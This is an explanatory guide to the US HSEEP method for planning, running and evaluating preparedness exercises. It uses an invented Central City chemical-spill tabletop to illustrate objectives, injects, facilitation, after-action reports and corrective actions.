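# Designing and judging tabletop exercises: the US Homeland Security Exercise and Evaluation Program (HSEEP)

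## What HSEEP is, and when a discussion is enough

The Homeland Security Exercise and Evaluation Program (HSEEP) is the US government's common method for planning, running and evaluating preparedness exercises, in which an organisation rehearses its response to an emergency such as a flood, an outbreak or a chemical spill. The Federal Emergency Management Agency (FEMA), part of the Department of Homeland Security (DHS), publishes HSEEP as guidance, which it calls doctrine, for federal bodies, local governments, businesses, hospitals and charities. HSEEP divides exercises into discussion-based ones, in which participants talk about what they would do, and operations-based ones, in which they do it in real time. A tabletop exercise, or tabletop, is a facilitated discussion of how a group would respond to a scenario.

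### History and cycle

The programme grew out of concern about terrorism. In 1998 Congress, worried about a catastrophic chemical or biological attack, authorised the Attorney General to help state and local public safety staff obtain training, equipment and exercises, according to DHS's *Homeland Security Exercise and Evaluation Program Volume I* (2003). The first volume of HSEEP came out in 2002, according to DHS's revised *Homeland Security Exercise and Evaluation Program Volume I* (2007), and later volumes covered evaluation, the planning process and sample documents. In April 2013 FEMA merged the volumes into one document of six chapters. The current version is FEMA's *Homeland Security Exercise and Evaluation Program (HSEEP)* (2020). It is dated January 2020, but FEMA released it on 5 February, according to its *NIMS Alert 03-20* (2020).

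FEMA used to plan a review of the doctrine every two years, according to its *Homeland Security Exercise and Evaluation Program (HSEEP) Course Participant Guide* (2020), the manual for its course on the 2013 edition. In the 2020 text, FEMA changed this to every six years, "or as needed", which made the next review due in early 2026. No new edition seems to have followed, though a review need not lead to one. In June 2026 FEMA announced in the Federal Register (2026) that it wanted to keep using its existing HSEEP forms, and it mentioned no new doctrine. For now, the 2020 text is the one to use.

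FEMA tells its course participants that there is no such thing as an "HSEEP compliant" exercise, and encourages them to adapt the method. Some FEMA grant programmes limit this freedom by requiring recipients to submit HSEEP documents. In the Federal Register notice, FEMA estimated that 253 state, local and tribal governments would make 471 submissions a year, taking 14,458 hours in total, or about 31 hours per submission.

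The method is a cycle that starts with programme management, in which senior leaders choose priorities for several years ahead, drawing on risk assessments, past incidents and the terms of their grants. For example, the leaders of Central City, an imaginary town in FEMA's samples where hazardous material has spilled, might choose public warning. In design and development, a planning team turns that priority into objectives, picks a type of exercise and writes a scenario. The next stage, conduct, is the exercise itself. In evaluation, observers compare what happened with the objectives. FEMA wants the team to start planning the evaluation at the meeting where it sets those objectives. In improvement planning, the findings become corrective actions, which feed into the next round of priorities.

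### The seven types

FEMA recognises four discussion-based types (seminar, workshop, tabletop and game) and three operations-based ones (drill, functional exercise and full-scale exercise). Any of the seven can end in an after-action report, the written analysis of what the exercise showed. The types differ in what participants do and what else they produce. The Central City examples in the last column are invented.

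| Type | What participants do | What comes out | In Central City |
|---|---|---|---|
| Seminar | Listen to presentations, panels or case studies | A shared understanding of a plan or policy | The emergency manager explains the alert procedure |
| Workshop | Work together on a defined product | A plan, procedure or agreement | Staff write the alert procedure |
| Tabletop | Talk through the problems a scenario raises | Recommended changes to existing plans | Staff discuss a tanker spill beside a school |
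| Game | Make decisions under rules and face the consequences | A comparison of strategies and a map of the critical decisions | Teams choose between sheltering and evacuation as a plume spreads |
| Drill | Carry out a single function, usually within one organisation | A result measured against a standard | Staff send a test alert against the clock |
| Functional exercise | Manage and coordinate a response in real time, usually with field movements simulated | An analysis of how a headquarters or operations centre performed | The operations centre runs the response to a spill that exists only in messages |
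| Full-scale exercise | Mobilise people and equipment, often from several agencies | Evidence on whether plans work together and what resources they need | Crews decontaminate volunteer casualties at a mock spill |

Seminars and workshops look similar, but seminar participants mostly listen, whereas workshop participants produce something, such as a mutual aid agreement in which neighbouring jurisdictions promise to help each other. FEMA advises seminar organisers to collect questions and recommendations from the audience, who may know things that the plan's writers did not. This improves the seminar but doesn't make it a workshop, because nobody redrafts the plan during the session.

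Workshops and tabletops are harder to tell apart, because FEMA allows a workshop to use a tabletop's scenario and slides. The choice usually depends on the state of the plan. According to FEMA's course page *Types of Training and Exercises*, tabletop participants work from existing operational plans, and they finish with a list of places where those plans should change. If Central City has no written procedure for approving an alert, its staff will spend a tabletop hurriedly inventing one, so the organisers should hold a workshop instead.

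In a game, unlike a tabletop, the rules and the players' decisions determine what happens next. A tabletop facilitator can read out the second hour of the spill regardless of what the players decided in the first. In a game with invented numbers, every five minutes of delay in the alert might expose another 40 residents, so a team that hesitates for ten minutes would begin its next turn with 80 more people to treat than a team that acted at once. The designers can write all the branches beforehand or work out the results during play. They do not need a computer. FEMA, for example, describes controllers, the staff who manage play, following a flow chart of decision points. The teams do not have to compete.

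People understandably confuse tabletops with functional exercises, because the fire engines usually stay in the station in both. In a functional exercise, managers do their own jobs in real time. They place calls, issue orders and ask for resources, and controllers answer in the role of the hospital or the railway company, while tabletop players only describe the call they would place. According to FEMA's course page, a tabletop also involves no equipment, deployed resources or time pressure. A discussion held inside the emergency operations centre, with everyone in labelled vests, is still a tabletop.

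Many exercises mix these forms. FEMA tells planners not to get "hung up" on the terminology, but asks them to describe the mixture and explain why they chose it. This advice is sensible as long as the explanation also makes clear which parts people talked through and which they performed.

### The rule for choosing, and a test of it

FEMA advises planners to consider a discussion-based exercise if they want people to go over a new plan or procedure together, and an operations-based exercise if they want to know whether responders can put it into practice.

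Training slides on the 2013 edition, *Homeland Security Exercise Evaluation Program (HSEEP)* (2014), illustrate the difference with two objectives for a chemical incident in Central City. In the discussion, players check whether the city's plan for activating its hazardous-materials staff meets criteria for hazardous-materials response and follows the National Incident Management System, the federal framework for organising a response. In the operation, evaluators judge whether those staff can mark off a hot zone, the area of greatest danger, and set up a decontamination site within 30 minutes of arriving. Players can compare a plan with criteria in a discussion, but they cannot find out whether staff would meet the 30-minute limit.

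FEMA lists validating plans and procedures among the goals of a tabletop, but it also describes operations-based exercises as validating them. A statement that an exercise "validated" a procedure could therefore mean that the procedure held up in discussion or that people managed to carry it out, and readers should check which the writer means.

FEMA's sample objective is a good test of the rule. Central City staff are to demonstrate that they can receive word of a hazardous-materials spill, write a public alert and send it through the city's notification system within 15 minutes of the first notification, following the communications annex of the emergency plan. FEMA presents this as a model of a well-written objective and does not specify a type of exercise for it.

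Suppose a planning team uses it for a tabletop, with times invented for this example. The facilitator announces the spill and asks how long the alert would take. Players say 5 minutes to draft it, 6 to approve it and 3 to send it. The total is 14 minutes, one minute under the target, and an evaluator might well record the objective as met. A month later the city runs a drill. Drafting and sending take as long as the players predicted, but the official who approves alerts is in a meeting with her phone off. Staff need 10 extra minutes to reach her, so approval takes 16 minutes instead of 6. The alert goes out after 24 minutes, nine minutes late.

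The city learned from the tabletop that its players know the steps, agree on their order and on who approves, and believe the whole process takes 14 minutes. That estimate is useful because it leaves only one minute of slack, so almost any delay will make the city miss its target, and the players could have noticed this during the discussion. But the city did not learn whether its staff can issue an alert in 14 minutes, or in any other time. The drill measured the time and located the delay, though one drill does not establish that 24 minutes is typical. Even if the approver had answered at once, a time of 14 minutes on a weekday afternoon would have been weak evidence of how long an alert takes at three in the morning.

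The tabletop was still worth holding. In an afternoon's discussion, a facilitator could have exposed the lack of a deputy by asking what happens when the approver does not answer. If the players had disagreed about who may approve an alert, the city would have had its finding immediately, and timing the procedure before fixing it would have been a waste of effort. A discussion can give good reason to think that a plan will fail, but if it reveals no problems, the city still knows little about whether its people can carry out the plan.

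A discussion is enough when the question is about the plan: who decides, on what authority, who has to agree, and what the text leaves out. The sample objective requires participants to demonstrate an ability within a time limit, which under FEMA's rule requires an operations-based exercise. A discussion can still include one timed step. The duty officer can write the alert in the room while an evaluator times it, which replaces the first of the three estimates with a measurement. The times for approval and sending are still estimates, and the report has to keep them separate from the measured time.

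### The distinction that DHS proposed to drop

The government once planned to drop the distinction between discussion-based and operations-based exercises, which is odd given how much depends on it. The National Exercise Division listed the change among its intended revisions in a February 2012 fact sheet, DHS's *Homeland Security Exercise and Evaluation Program (HSEEP)*, reasoning that naming the specific type of exercise "simplifies and clarifies guidance".

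The final 2013 text does not seem to have adopted the proposal to drop the categories. The accompanying information sheet, *Homeland Security Exercise and Evaluation Program (HSEEP) April 2013 Revision* (2013), lists the key changes, and dropping the categories is not among them. FEMA's course on that edition and the 2014 slides sort all seven exercise types into the two categories, which also appear in the 2020 text. None of these documents gives a reason for the reversal.

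The 2012 proposal had some merit. A planner learns very little about how to run an exercise from knowing that it is discussion-based, since a seminar and a game have almost nothing in common as events. But the category matters a good deal to someone judging the results, because it distinguishes actions that evaluators observed from those that participants only said they would take.

### Progressive planning

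In the same fact sheet, DHS also announced that a "progressive" approach would replace the earlier "building block" approach, and this change lasted. The building block approach implied that an organisation should work through the exercise types in order, from seminar to full-scale exercise. In the progressive approach, an organisation runs a series of exercises that share a set of objectives and grow more complex over time. FEMA now writes that this "does not always imply a linear progression of exercise types". The course guide to the 2013 edition made the point slightly more strongly, without the word "always".

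FEMA still teaches something close to the old ladder. Its course page *Continuum of Exercises* ranks the types from the seminar, which needs the least commitment, to the full-scale exercise, which needs the most. This is a fair rough guide to cost but a misleading syllabus. Timothy Riecker, who designs and evaluates exercises, writes in *Preparedness Exercises* (2017) that he has worked on tabletops and drills far more complex than some full-scale exercises. He worries that the ladder leads people to dismiss everything below the functional exercise. He offers experience and no data, but the number of vehicles in an exercise plainly does not determine how hard its problem is.

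Riecker would usually hold a discussion-based exercise before an operations-based one, because an organisation needs to know that a plan's assumptions are sound before it tests the tactics. He makes an exception for very hands-on procedures, where staff might need only a workshop to write the procedure and a drill to practise it.

Central City's alert could mostly follow such a path. Staff might write the procedure in a workshop and then run the drill that takes 24 minutes. If the problem is who has the authority to approve the alert, the city's leaders could hold a tabletop on delegation and name two deputies. Staff would then run a second drill at night, with the usual approver deliberately unavailable. The tabletop looks like a step down on the old ladder, but the objective has still become harder. A full-scale exercise with crews in protective suits would cost far more, and the city would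 learn little else from it about how fast it can warn people.

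## Writing the objectives, scenario, injects and questions

Suppose Central City goes ahead with its tabletop on delegation, because the drill showed that an alert stalls when staff cannot reach the official who approves it. FEMA says the planning team should set the purpose, scope, objectives and evaluation criteria, in that order, before writing the scenario.

### Why the scenario comes late

The purpose of an exercise comes from the organisation's priorities and from problems that earlier exercises exposed. Central City's purpose is to settle who approves an alert when the director of emergency management can't be reached, a problem that the drill exposed. The scope covers the type of exercise, who takes part, where it happens and how long it lasts. Central City's exercise is a half-day tabletop for 24 people. The objectives state what the participants should achieve, and the evaluation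 criteria state what an evaluator must hear to conclude that they achieved it.

By then the team has little left to invent. The director has to be unreachable, so the spill happens on a Friday evening while she is on a plane. Residents have to need a warning, so the tanker leaks an invisible vapour next to a school where parents are arriving for a concert.

A team that chooses the scenario first might pick a fuel tanker exploding outside a full stadium, then write objectives to fit it. The players would discuss burns, traffic, hospital beds and the governor, and spend two minutes on the approval of alerts. Everyone in town would have heard the explosion, and on a match day the director would probably be at her desk, so the problem that the drill exposed would never come up, however absorbing the players found the exercise.

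Dausey, Buehler and Lurie (2007), in *Designing and conducting tabletop exercises to assess public health preparedness*, similarly advise building a tabletop around "issue areas", the problems that matter most locally, and fitting the scenario to them. Their advice draws on 31 tabletops that they and their collaborators, many at the research organisation RAND, designed, ran and evaluated with state and local health departments in 13 US states between 2003 and 2006. The sessions lasted two to eight hours and dealt with outbreaks such as smallpox, plague, botulism and pandemic influenza. For one set of influenza exercises, they first met local stakeholders, who chose disease surveillance, medical surge capacity, control measures other than drugs, and antiviral medicines as the issue areas. They then wrote a scenario that covered all four, followed by the decisions players would face and the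 facilitator's prompts.

This advice comes from experience, not a controlled comparison. The exercises differed in scenario, aim and facilitation, the departments were not a random sample, and Dausey and colleagues do not call their recommendations proven. But they drew on far more exercises than most people who write about tabletops, who typically describe one. They also report that departments fairly consistently identified gaps that earlier exercises or real events had exposed and nobody had fixed. This complicates their advice, because players in a tabletop built around a known problem can simply identify it again. Central City already knows that its approver can be out of reach, so its players need to come away with a remedy.

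Some objectives call for a big scenario. *Communications-Specific Tabletop Exercise Methodology*, an undated guide from the Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA), another part of DHS, recommends a disaster large enough to draw in as many agencies as possible, because the exercise tests whether they can talk to one another. The guide cites the 2007 edition of HSEEP. Central City's question concerns one signature, so extra players would have little to do. Dausey and colleagues also point out that people may be less willing to risk a mistake depending on who else is in the room.

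FEMA describes five planning meetings: concept and objectives, initial, midterm, events list and final. Central City needs only three, because FEMA lets organisers of simpler exercises merge the first two, and the events-list meeting is for operations-based exercises. In the *Exercise Planner Handbook* for its packaged tabletops, CISA (2023) puts the first meeting three months before the exercise, the midterm meeting six to eight weeks before and the final one two weeks before. Nobody should make major changes from the final meeting onwards. In a small town, it can be hard to decide whether the people who know the alert procedure best should plan or play, since they are useful in both roles. CISA's handbook advises against having anyone do both. FEMA accepts it where staff are short, provided the planners don't reveal details of the exercise.

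### An objective that a discussion can answer

FEMA's model objective asks staff to demonstrate that they can send an alert within 15 minutes, which a discussion cannot show. The lazy repair is to replace "demonstrate" with "discuss". Several of the sample objectives in CISA's handbook have this weakness: one asks participants to review their business continuity plans in the aftermath of a violent attack. Players meet an objective like that by talking, whatever they say. A better objective asks for something that the group might fail to produce:

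> By the end of the first module, Central City staff will identify who may approve a public alert about a hazardous-materials spill when they cannot reach the director of emergency management, how long the duty officer should wait for the director before asking that person, and which sentences of the Communications Annex must change.

An evaluator can check this against a job title, a number of minutes and a list of sentences. If the players cannot agree on a deputy, they have missed the objective, and the city learns what they disagreed about.

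The 15-minute limit now moves to the capability target, the threshold that the city sets for itself. FEMA builds a target from a critical task, a size (which it calls the impact) and a time limit, and expects organisations to base their targets on their own risk assessments. Central City's target, with an invented population figure, might read: "Within 15 minutes of first notification, approve and send a public alert to 6,000 residents around one hazardous-materials release." The critical tasks needed to reach it are logging the report, writing the alert, getting it approved and sending it.

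The tabletop deals only with approval, so the exercise evaluation guide, the form that tells evaluators what to look for, should cover only approval. Two lines of it could look like this:

| Critical task | What players should be able to say | What the evaluator writes down |
|---|---|---|
| Get the alert approved under the present plan | Who may approve it in the director's absence, and which passage of the annex gives that authority; or that the annex names nobody | The job title and passage, any disagreement, and whether players raised the matter without a prompt |
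| Hand approval to a deputy | How many minutes the duty officer waits, and which deputy staff can reach at night | The minutes and job title agreed, any objections, and the sentences to change |

The form has no box for "target met", because an evaluator who finds one will be tempted to tick it.

### Injects and the events list

An inject is a piece of new scenario information that staff give to players to prompt a decision. In its 2020 doctrine, FEMA ties the term to exercises in which people act, writing that injects serve "to drive operations-based exercise play". It also places the master scenario events list, the timed list of injects and expected player actions, among the documents for operations-based exercises. In a tabletop, the scenario is in the situation manual, which every participant receives, and in the facilitator guide, which only facilitators see. FEMA's training follows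 the same division, according to *NDEMU Course Availability for Quarter 1, 2026*, the course list of its emergency management university. Injects are taught in a course on control and simulation, which deals with functional and full-scale exercises. The course on exercise design covers objectives and the choice of exercise type.

Planners use injects in tabletops anyway. In CISA's handbook, the facilitator stimulates discussion with situation updates, which are injects under another name. Some updates are for individual players, and the facilitator "decides who gets a message". The communications guide uses "inject" for an unplanned change to the scenario that a facilitator introduces to draw a response, and it calls the detailed breakdown of a tabletop scenario a master scenario events list. FEMA is not strict about it either, since it expects the midterm planning meeting to produce a scenario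 that includes injects if the team holds no separate meeting on the events list.

The communications guide also has a good sample scenario, in which a tanker leaks a chemical on a road bridge in Las Vegas. It has 12 sub-events, timed from 6:27 to 7:50 in the morning. At 6:29, for example, police read the number on the tanker's hazard placards, and the mobile phone network at the site is overloaded. After every sub-event, the facilitator asks who needs to communicate with whom, for what purpose, by what means, and what happens next. CISA tells planners to revise the scenario if a sub-event does not lead players to an action that involves communication.

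Each inject should change what at least one player would do. An overloaded mobile network does this, because everyone who planned to use a mobile phone has to name another channel. A news helicopter overhead is worth including only if someone in the room has to deal with the press or the airspace.

FEMA lists ten fields for an entry in the events list. Here they are for one invented inject, in a scenario where the city first hears of the spill at 17:45:

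| Field | Entry |
|---|---|
| Event number | 4 |
| Scenario time | Friday, 17:52 |
| Event type | Inject |
| Inject mode | Telephone message, which the facilitator reads aloud |
| From | The director's assistant, who is not playing |
| To | The duty officer |
| Message | "The director's flight left at 17:30. She lands at 19:30 and her phone is off." |
| Expected response | The duty officer says who else may approve the alert and cites the annex, or says that the annex names nobody |
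| Exercise objective | Identify who approves an alert when staff cannot reach the director |
| Notes | Record whether anyone opens the annex. If nobody has mentioned approval after five minutes of discussion, release event 5 |

This entry belongs in the facilitator guide. The players' manual in CISA's packages contains the scenario and the discussion questions, whereas the communications guide leaves the script out of the players' version. The communications guide's approach is better for Central City, because players who can read ahead will know about the flight before the spill begins.

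The entry also contains an expected action, which is what the planners expect a player to do or, in a tabletop, to say they would do. Tabletop organisers have borrowed this idea too. In *AP HSEEP TTX in a Box EDT Instructions*, written for a packaged tabletop, evaluators receive guides that list "Expected Player Actions".

Event 5 is a contingency inject, which staff release only if an important expected action does not happen, to give players another chance to meet the objective. Suppose the players have spent five minutes polishing the wording of the alert. The facilitator announces that it is 17:58 and that the head of the school has called to ask why nobody has told her anything. The players now know that the alert has not gone out, and they have to work out why. Telling them that the deputy mayor is free to sign would give away the answer.

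The value of this second chance depends on the purpose of the exercise. Dausey and colleagues began by assuming that one tabletop could train people, build relationships and evaluate a response at once, but came to think that planners must decide which matters most. In training, a facilitator who sees players describe a flawed response can reasonably stop and help them rethink it, but in an evaluation that help changes the result the evaluator is there to record. A contingency inject is useful when the rest of the module depends on a point the players have missed. But it hides a failure if the players needed event 5 to prompt them and the report credits them with finding the deputy themselves. Nobody would give them that prompt in a real spill. An easy remedy is for the evaluator to note what the players said before and after the inject, and for the report to keep the two separate.

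### Questions and the clock

In a half-day session for Central City, with invented numbers, 24 players sit at three tables of eight. The opening takes 20 minutes, three modules take 50 minutes each, and there is one 15-minute break. A 30-minute hotwash follows, in which players discuss strengths and weaknesses, and the last 25 minutes are for feedback forms and closing. The total is 240 minutes. CISA's sample agenda also fills four hours, but has 170 minutes of modules and only 30 for the hotwash and closing. The Central City session has 20 fewer minutes of play, mostly so that evaluators can clear up what they misheard before the players go home.

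A four-hour exercise gives each player little time to speak. If 24 players sit at three tables of eight, a 50-minute module leaves 30 minutes for discussion at the tables after the facilitator takes five minutes to present the situation and each table takes five to report back. That is under four minutes per player. With four questions, each question gets 7.5 minutes, or 56 seconds per player. A single group of 24 needs fewer facilitators and has no tables to report back, so it would have 45 minutes for discussion, but each player would have less than two minutes for the whole module.

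The Las Vegas scenario runs faster, with 12 sub-events and four questions for each. CISA's sample agenda allows two and a half hours of play, including a break of about 15 minutes, which leaves less than three minutes per question. That may be enough to establish who calls whom on which channel, but it would not be enough for people to agree on who can commit the city to a public warning. For Central City, even four questions in a module is close to the limit. CISA's handbook advises planners to fit the questions to the time available and to keep about six spare ones in the facilitator's copy, in case a module runs ahead of schedule.

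Questions need careful wording because the players have so little time. Asked "How would you communicate with the public?", eight people can spend seven minutes listing channels without disagreeing about anything. A more specific prompt makes them choose: "It is 17:52. The draft alert has been ready for two minutes, and the director is out of reach until 19:30. Do you send it now? Who decides, and which passage of the annex allows it?" The players may well find that two of them each thought the decision was theirs. Questions about who does what led to similar surprises in the exercises that Dausey and colleagues ran. At a few sites, the police learned that they were responsible for transporting laboratory samples.

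Dausey and colleagues write that decision-making in a tabletop must be "forced, targeted, and time delineated". Their example, from a smallpox outbreak, is "Should schools be closed at this point?" The players have a limited time to decide, and the facilitator makes sure they do so before it ends. CISA's handbook, by contrast, describes discussion times as open-ended, encourages players to reach in-depth decisions "without time pressure", and does not require the group to get through every item.

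Open discussion suits a session whose main purpose is for agencies to get to know one another. Central City needs its discussion to produce a name and a number of minutes, so it should set a time limit. Picking a deputy in seven minutes at the table does not show that staff would find one that quickly during a spill, so nobody should report that time as a finding. People who are short of time may also agree just to finish, so the evaluator should record who objected.

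The question about the director's flight also belongs early in the day. Dausey and colleagues warn that players and facilitators may tire late in an exercise, which can make a response look weaker than it is. Central City could put approval in the first module and leave for later two smaller matters that have their own objectives: how to warn residents who do not read English, and who may correct a mistaken alert.

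### Local detail and reusable packages

Few towns employ professional exercise writers, and a ready-made package saves them much of the work. CISA's package includes templates for the invitation, situation manual, slides, feedback forms and after-action report, along with a handbook for facilitators and evaluators. Planners fill in the highlighted fields, keep or replace the objectives, and add, delete or change the questions. They then have to make each change in every document it affects, which is tedious, and a slide that contradicts the manual will take time away from the discussion.

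Dausey and colleagues found that even an outdated hospital name, or a disease that progresses at the wrong speed, can damage an exercise's credibility and take participants out of their roles. One of their projects nevertheless produced ten reusable exercise templates, which they tested in 13 local health departments. They noted that most public health exercises are designed for a single use, even though responses to different biological threats have much in common. *Enhancing the design, conduct and evaluation of public health emergency preparedness exercises*, a 2025 review by Chambers, Khan and colleagues, goes further and includes a set of all-purpose exercise cards for chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear releases.

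Central City can safely borrow the agenda, the forms and the tanker scenario, but somebody local has to check the street names, the shift times and who has a login for the notification system. The communications guide suggests that the facilitator visit sites such as the dispatch centre and the scene of the imagined incident beforehand, which takes an afternoon in a small town. Dausey and colleagues had the impression that outsiders with no stake in local relationships gave useful advice, though they never ran an exercise without outsiders for comparison.

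The city has to write the objectives and the main questions itself. A package can supply a general question about approving public messages, but only someone who has read the report on the drill would think of putting the director on a plane in the scenario.

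## Running the session, reporting and correcting

Central City has an objective, a scenario and 24 players at three tables, but it still needs people to run the discussion and others to record the results.

### Who does what

Under FEMA's scheme, an exercise director is in charge overall and opens the session. A lead facilitator presents the scenario and keeps the discussion on the objectives. If the players split into groups, each table also has its own facilitator. A lead evaluator recruits, trains and assigns the evaluators, who should know the subjects they are observing. If organisers use note takers, they record what people say. Other staff look after safety, registration, the room and refreshments.

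A small town cannot spare that many people. Central City could manage with seven (an invented figure): the exercise director, a facilitator at each table, and an evaluator at each table who also takes notes. One facilitator and one evaluator would also serve as the leads.

The facilitator should not be the only recorder. According to FEMA, a note taker frees the facilitator to draw out information and ask follow-up questions, which is hard to do while writing down the previous answer. Facilitators also want their session to go well, and may remember the answer a group reached better than the minutes when nobody had one. FEMA still asks facilitators to keep notes, which gives the evaluators a second account to compare with their own.

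The scenario has put the director of emergency management on a plane, which leaves her free to serve as exercise director, but the players would then have to discuss who may act in her place while she watches. She could instead open the session, tell the players she wants to hear where the procedure fails, and go back to her office until the hotwash.

### Pressing a vague answer

The facilitator at the second table might read out the message about the director's flight and ask the duty officer what she does now. If she replies, "We would coordinate with the county," and people nod, a tired facilitator would move on.

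This facilitator asks whom she would call. She says she would call the county's emergency management office. He points out that it is 17:52 on a Friday and asks who would pick up. She remembers that the office closes at five, so she would need the county's duty officer. He asks how she would reach that person. A police lieutenant says that the county dispatch centre can page the duty officer at any hour, and that its number is on the wall of the city's operations room. The facilitator asks when she would call, and she says by 17:55. Her answer now has a person, a channel and a time, so he asks what she wants the county to do. She says, "Approve the alert." The lieutenant says he thought that was the deputy mayor's job. A fire captain had always assumed it was the job of the incident commander, the officer in charge at the scene.

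Nobody would have noticed this disagreement if the facilitator had accepted the first answer. Dausey and colleagues found that questioning exposed problems in larger plans too. Most of the local health departments in their exercises had some plan for treating extra patients at alternative sites, but few of the plans were detailed enough to withstand even modest questioning. One participant had tents and beds ready but said, "we just don't have pop-up people to staff them."

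The facilitator's questions did not suggest the answers. If he had asked "Wouldn't you page the county duty officer?", the player would probably have said yes, and the evaluator would have recorded a procedure that came from the facilitator. The facilitator should also stop asking if a player says she doesn't know, because the evaluator can use that answer and more questions would only embarrass her.

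How much a facilitator should talk depends on the purpose of the session. In 7 of Dausey and colleagues' 31 tabletops, the facilitator did little more than introduce the scenario and read out updates. In 11, the facilitator occasionally joined in to ask for clarification or raise a missed issue, and in the other 13, the facilitator led the discussion throughout. These counts do not show which approach works best, because the facilitator's role varied with the aims of the exercise.

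In Central City, the facilitator should keep quiet after the fire captain speaks. Three people have just found out they disagree, and the evaluator needs to see whether anyone opens the Communications Annex and who gives way to whom. The facilitator should wait while players look something up, even if the pause is uncomfortable, but he has to step in if one person takes over the discussion or somebody starts blaming a colleague.

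### Blame and rank

FEMA wants organisers to remind players that they are making decisions in a "no-fault environment", and wants evaluators to record what happens without attributing it to individuals. For *Lessons We Don't Learn*, Donahue and Tuohy (2006) interviewed emergency responders, read reports on major incidents and spent a day with 11 senior incident managers. The managers said, however, that most exercises have a punitive tone. They said designers have a correct solution in mind, do not reveal it, and criticise players who fail to find it, so people stay away for fear of embarrassment. A group of 11 is too small to show how common this is, but organisers can easily avoid it by explaining the objectives at the start. For example, Central City can tell its players, without mentioning the flight, that the first module is about approving alerts in the director's absence.

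The no-fault rule protects participants, but evaluators should still report faults in the plan. If nobody could find a passage in the annex giving a deputy the authority to approve, the evaluator has to write that down. Leaving out names does little in a small town, where everyone knows who the duty officer is, so it helps to write the finding about the annex. But Donahue and Tuohy heard that agencies afraid of blame edit their reports so heavily that too little detail remains for anyone to act on.

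Rank also affects what people say. If Central City put duty officers and dispatchers at one table and chiefs at another, the junior staff would be freer to describe what happens at night, including where it differs from what their chief believes. At mixed tables, the people who know the procedure sit with those who can change it, and they would have to work together in a real spill anyway. Chambers and colleagues include how organisers group participants among the things that can strengthen an exercise, but 10 of the 15 studies they reviewed describe a single exercise, so the choice is largely a matter of judgement.

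Mixed tables suit Central City better, because the first module has to end with a named deputy and the duty officers cannot appoint one. To limit the influence of rank, the facilitators could ask everyone to write down, before any discussion, who they think is allowed to approve the alert. The evaluators would then have 24 independent answers.

### From a note to a finding

The evaluator at the second table writes this during the discussion:

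> At 17:52, the duty officer said they would ask the county to approve. The police lieutenant would ask the deputy mayor, and the fire captain would ask the incident commander. Nobody opened the annex for four minutes, until the facilitator asked which passage applied. The annex lists only the director.

In the hotwash, the evaluator reads her note back to the table. The lieutenant explains that he named the deputy mayor because she approved an alert during a flood two years ago, although nobody changed the annex afterwards. The evaluator could not have learned this by watching. In their later exercises, Dausey and colleagues also had players draft an initial action plan at this point. Central City's players propose that the duty officer try the director for three minutes, then call the deputy mayor, and then the fire chief.

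FEMA also recommends a debrief, in which facilitators and evaluators compare what they saw. In this case, they learn that the players at the first table found the gap without help, while those at the third never opened the annex. The report should include all three results, because a reader who heard only about the first table would think staff know their plan well.

The evaluators then look for the root cause, which FEMA defines as the most basic reason why an expected action did not happen. They work backwards, asking what caused each step. The duty officer turned to the county because she knew of nobody in the city who could approve the alert. She knew of nobody because the annex lists only the director. It lists nobody else because its writers assumed that staff could always reach the director.

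A simple way to check a remedy is to ask whether it would have changed what happened. An analysis that stopped at the first step might recommend training. But even if the duty officer had known the annex by heart, she would have had nobody to call, so the city has to change the annex.

The after-action report sorts observations into strengths and areas for improvement. FEMA asks for a clear statement of the issue, a brief analysis and the impact. A weak version might read:

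> Communication and coordination on public alerts need improvement. Staff would benefit from further training.

This would fit almost any exercise in any town, and nobody could tell from it what to fix. A stronger version reads:

The Communications Annex allows only the director of emergency management to approve a public alert. With the director on a flight, players at one table named three different people they thought could approve it, but none could cite a passage that gave the authority. Under the annex, staff would have had to wait 98 minutes for her to land. In an earlier drill, staff lost 10 minutes because they could not reach her. Players only discussed the approval, so the exercise did not measure how long a deputy would take.

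The 98 minutes run from 17:52 to 19:30, when the director lands. The observation includes the drill because FEMA advises evaluators to focus on issues that are critical to the mission or form a trend. The last sentence is there so that readers don't mistake a discussion for a timed test.

The exercise director sends the draft to the organisations that took part, and their leaders review it. The leaders then hold an after-action meeting to agree on the findings, the corrective actions, the deadlines and who is responsible for each action. In Central City, the city attorney might point out at this meeting that the deputy mayor cannot approve alerts until the mayor signs a delegation, which the players could not have settled in the tabletop. The meeting can also weaken the report if a chief who dislikes a finding asks for milder wording. He may be right about the facts, but he should have to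 show which part of the evaluators' notes is wrong.

### A corrective action that can fail

The improvement plan lists corrective actions, each with an owner and a deadline. FEMA's doctrine gives a sample corrective action that is meant to be specific, measurable, achievable, relevant and time-bound. In it, Central City will hold a seminar to clear up confusion over roles, responsibilities and authorities among the organisations that respond to hazardous-materials incidents. The city is to complete final planning by 1 September 2020, which FEMA counts as 90 days, and identify everyone it needs to invite by 15 September, or 105 days.

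The planners would therefore finish planning the seminar two weeks before they knew who should attend. The sample has no date for the seminar itself and no named owner. Its worst fault is that the city could complete the action by holding the seminar, even if everyone was still confused afterwards. A seminar is a reasonable remedy when the roles are clear on paper and people don't know them, but it will not settle who is in charge when two organisations both believe they are.

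A version with a test of success could read:

> Within 30 days, the director of emergency management will list every organisation that responds to hazardous-materials incidents in Central City and name a representative of each. Within 60 days, the representatives will agree on one page stating who commands at the scene, who warns the public and who closes roads. The director will hold the seminar within 90 days. Within 120 days, an evaluator will telephone a supervisor on duty at each organisation, without notice, describe a spill and ask who does each job. The action is complete when every supervisor gives the agreed answers. If any does not, the director will find out why, correct the page or the briefing, and have the evaluator call again.

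Some of the supervisors called will have missed the seminar, as would be the case in a real spill. The calls test only whether people know their roles, which is all the seminar was supposed to improve.

The approval problem needs a different action because the city doesn't yet have a rule that a seminar could explain. The city attorney could draft the delegation within 30 days, and the director could amend the annex within 45. Within 90 days, staff would run a night drill with the director unavailable. The action would stay open until they sent a test alert within 15 minutes.

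FEMA advises organisations to track corrective actions until they are complete and to have a system for validating completed ones. The Tennessee Emergency Management Agency (TEMA) assigns this tracking to its exercise manager, according to its *Corrective Action Program*. Where possible, someone other than an action's owner should decide whether it has passed its test.

### Whether the corrections get made

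Donahue and Tuohy found the same problems in report after report on major US incidents: unclear command, failed communications, weak plans, and poor management of resources and public information. They left out reports on exercises, so their evidence that lessons recur comes from real events. They acknowledge that responders put most of their effort into these functions and so are most likely to notice problems there. But the 11 managers in their study believed that agencies were solving many of the same problems anew each time.

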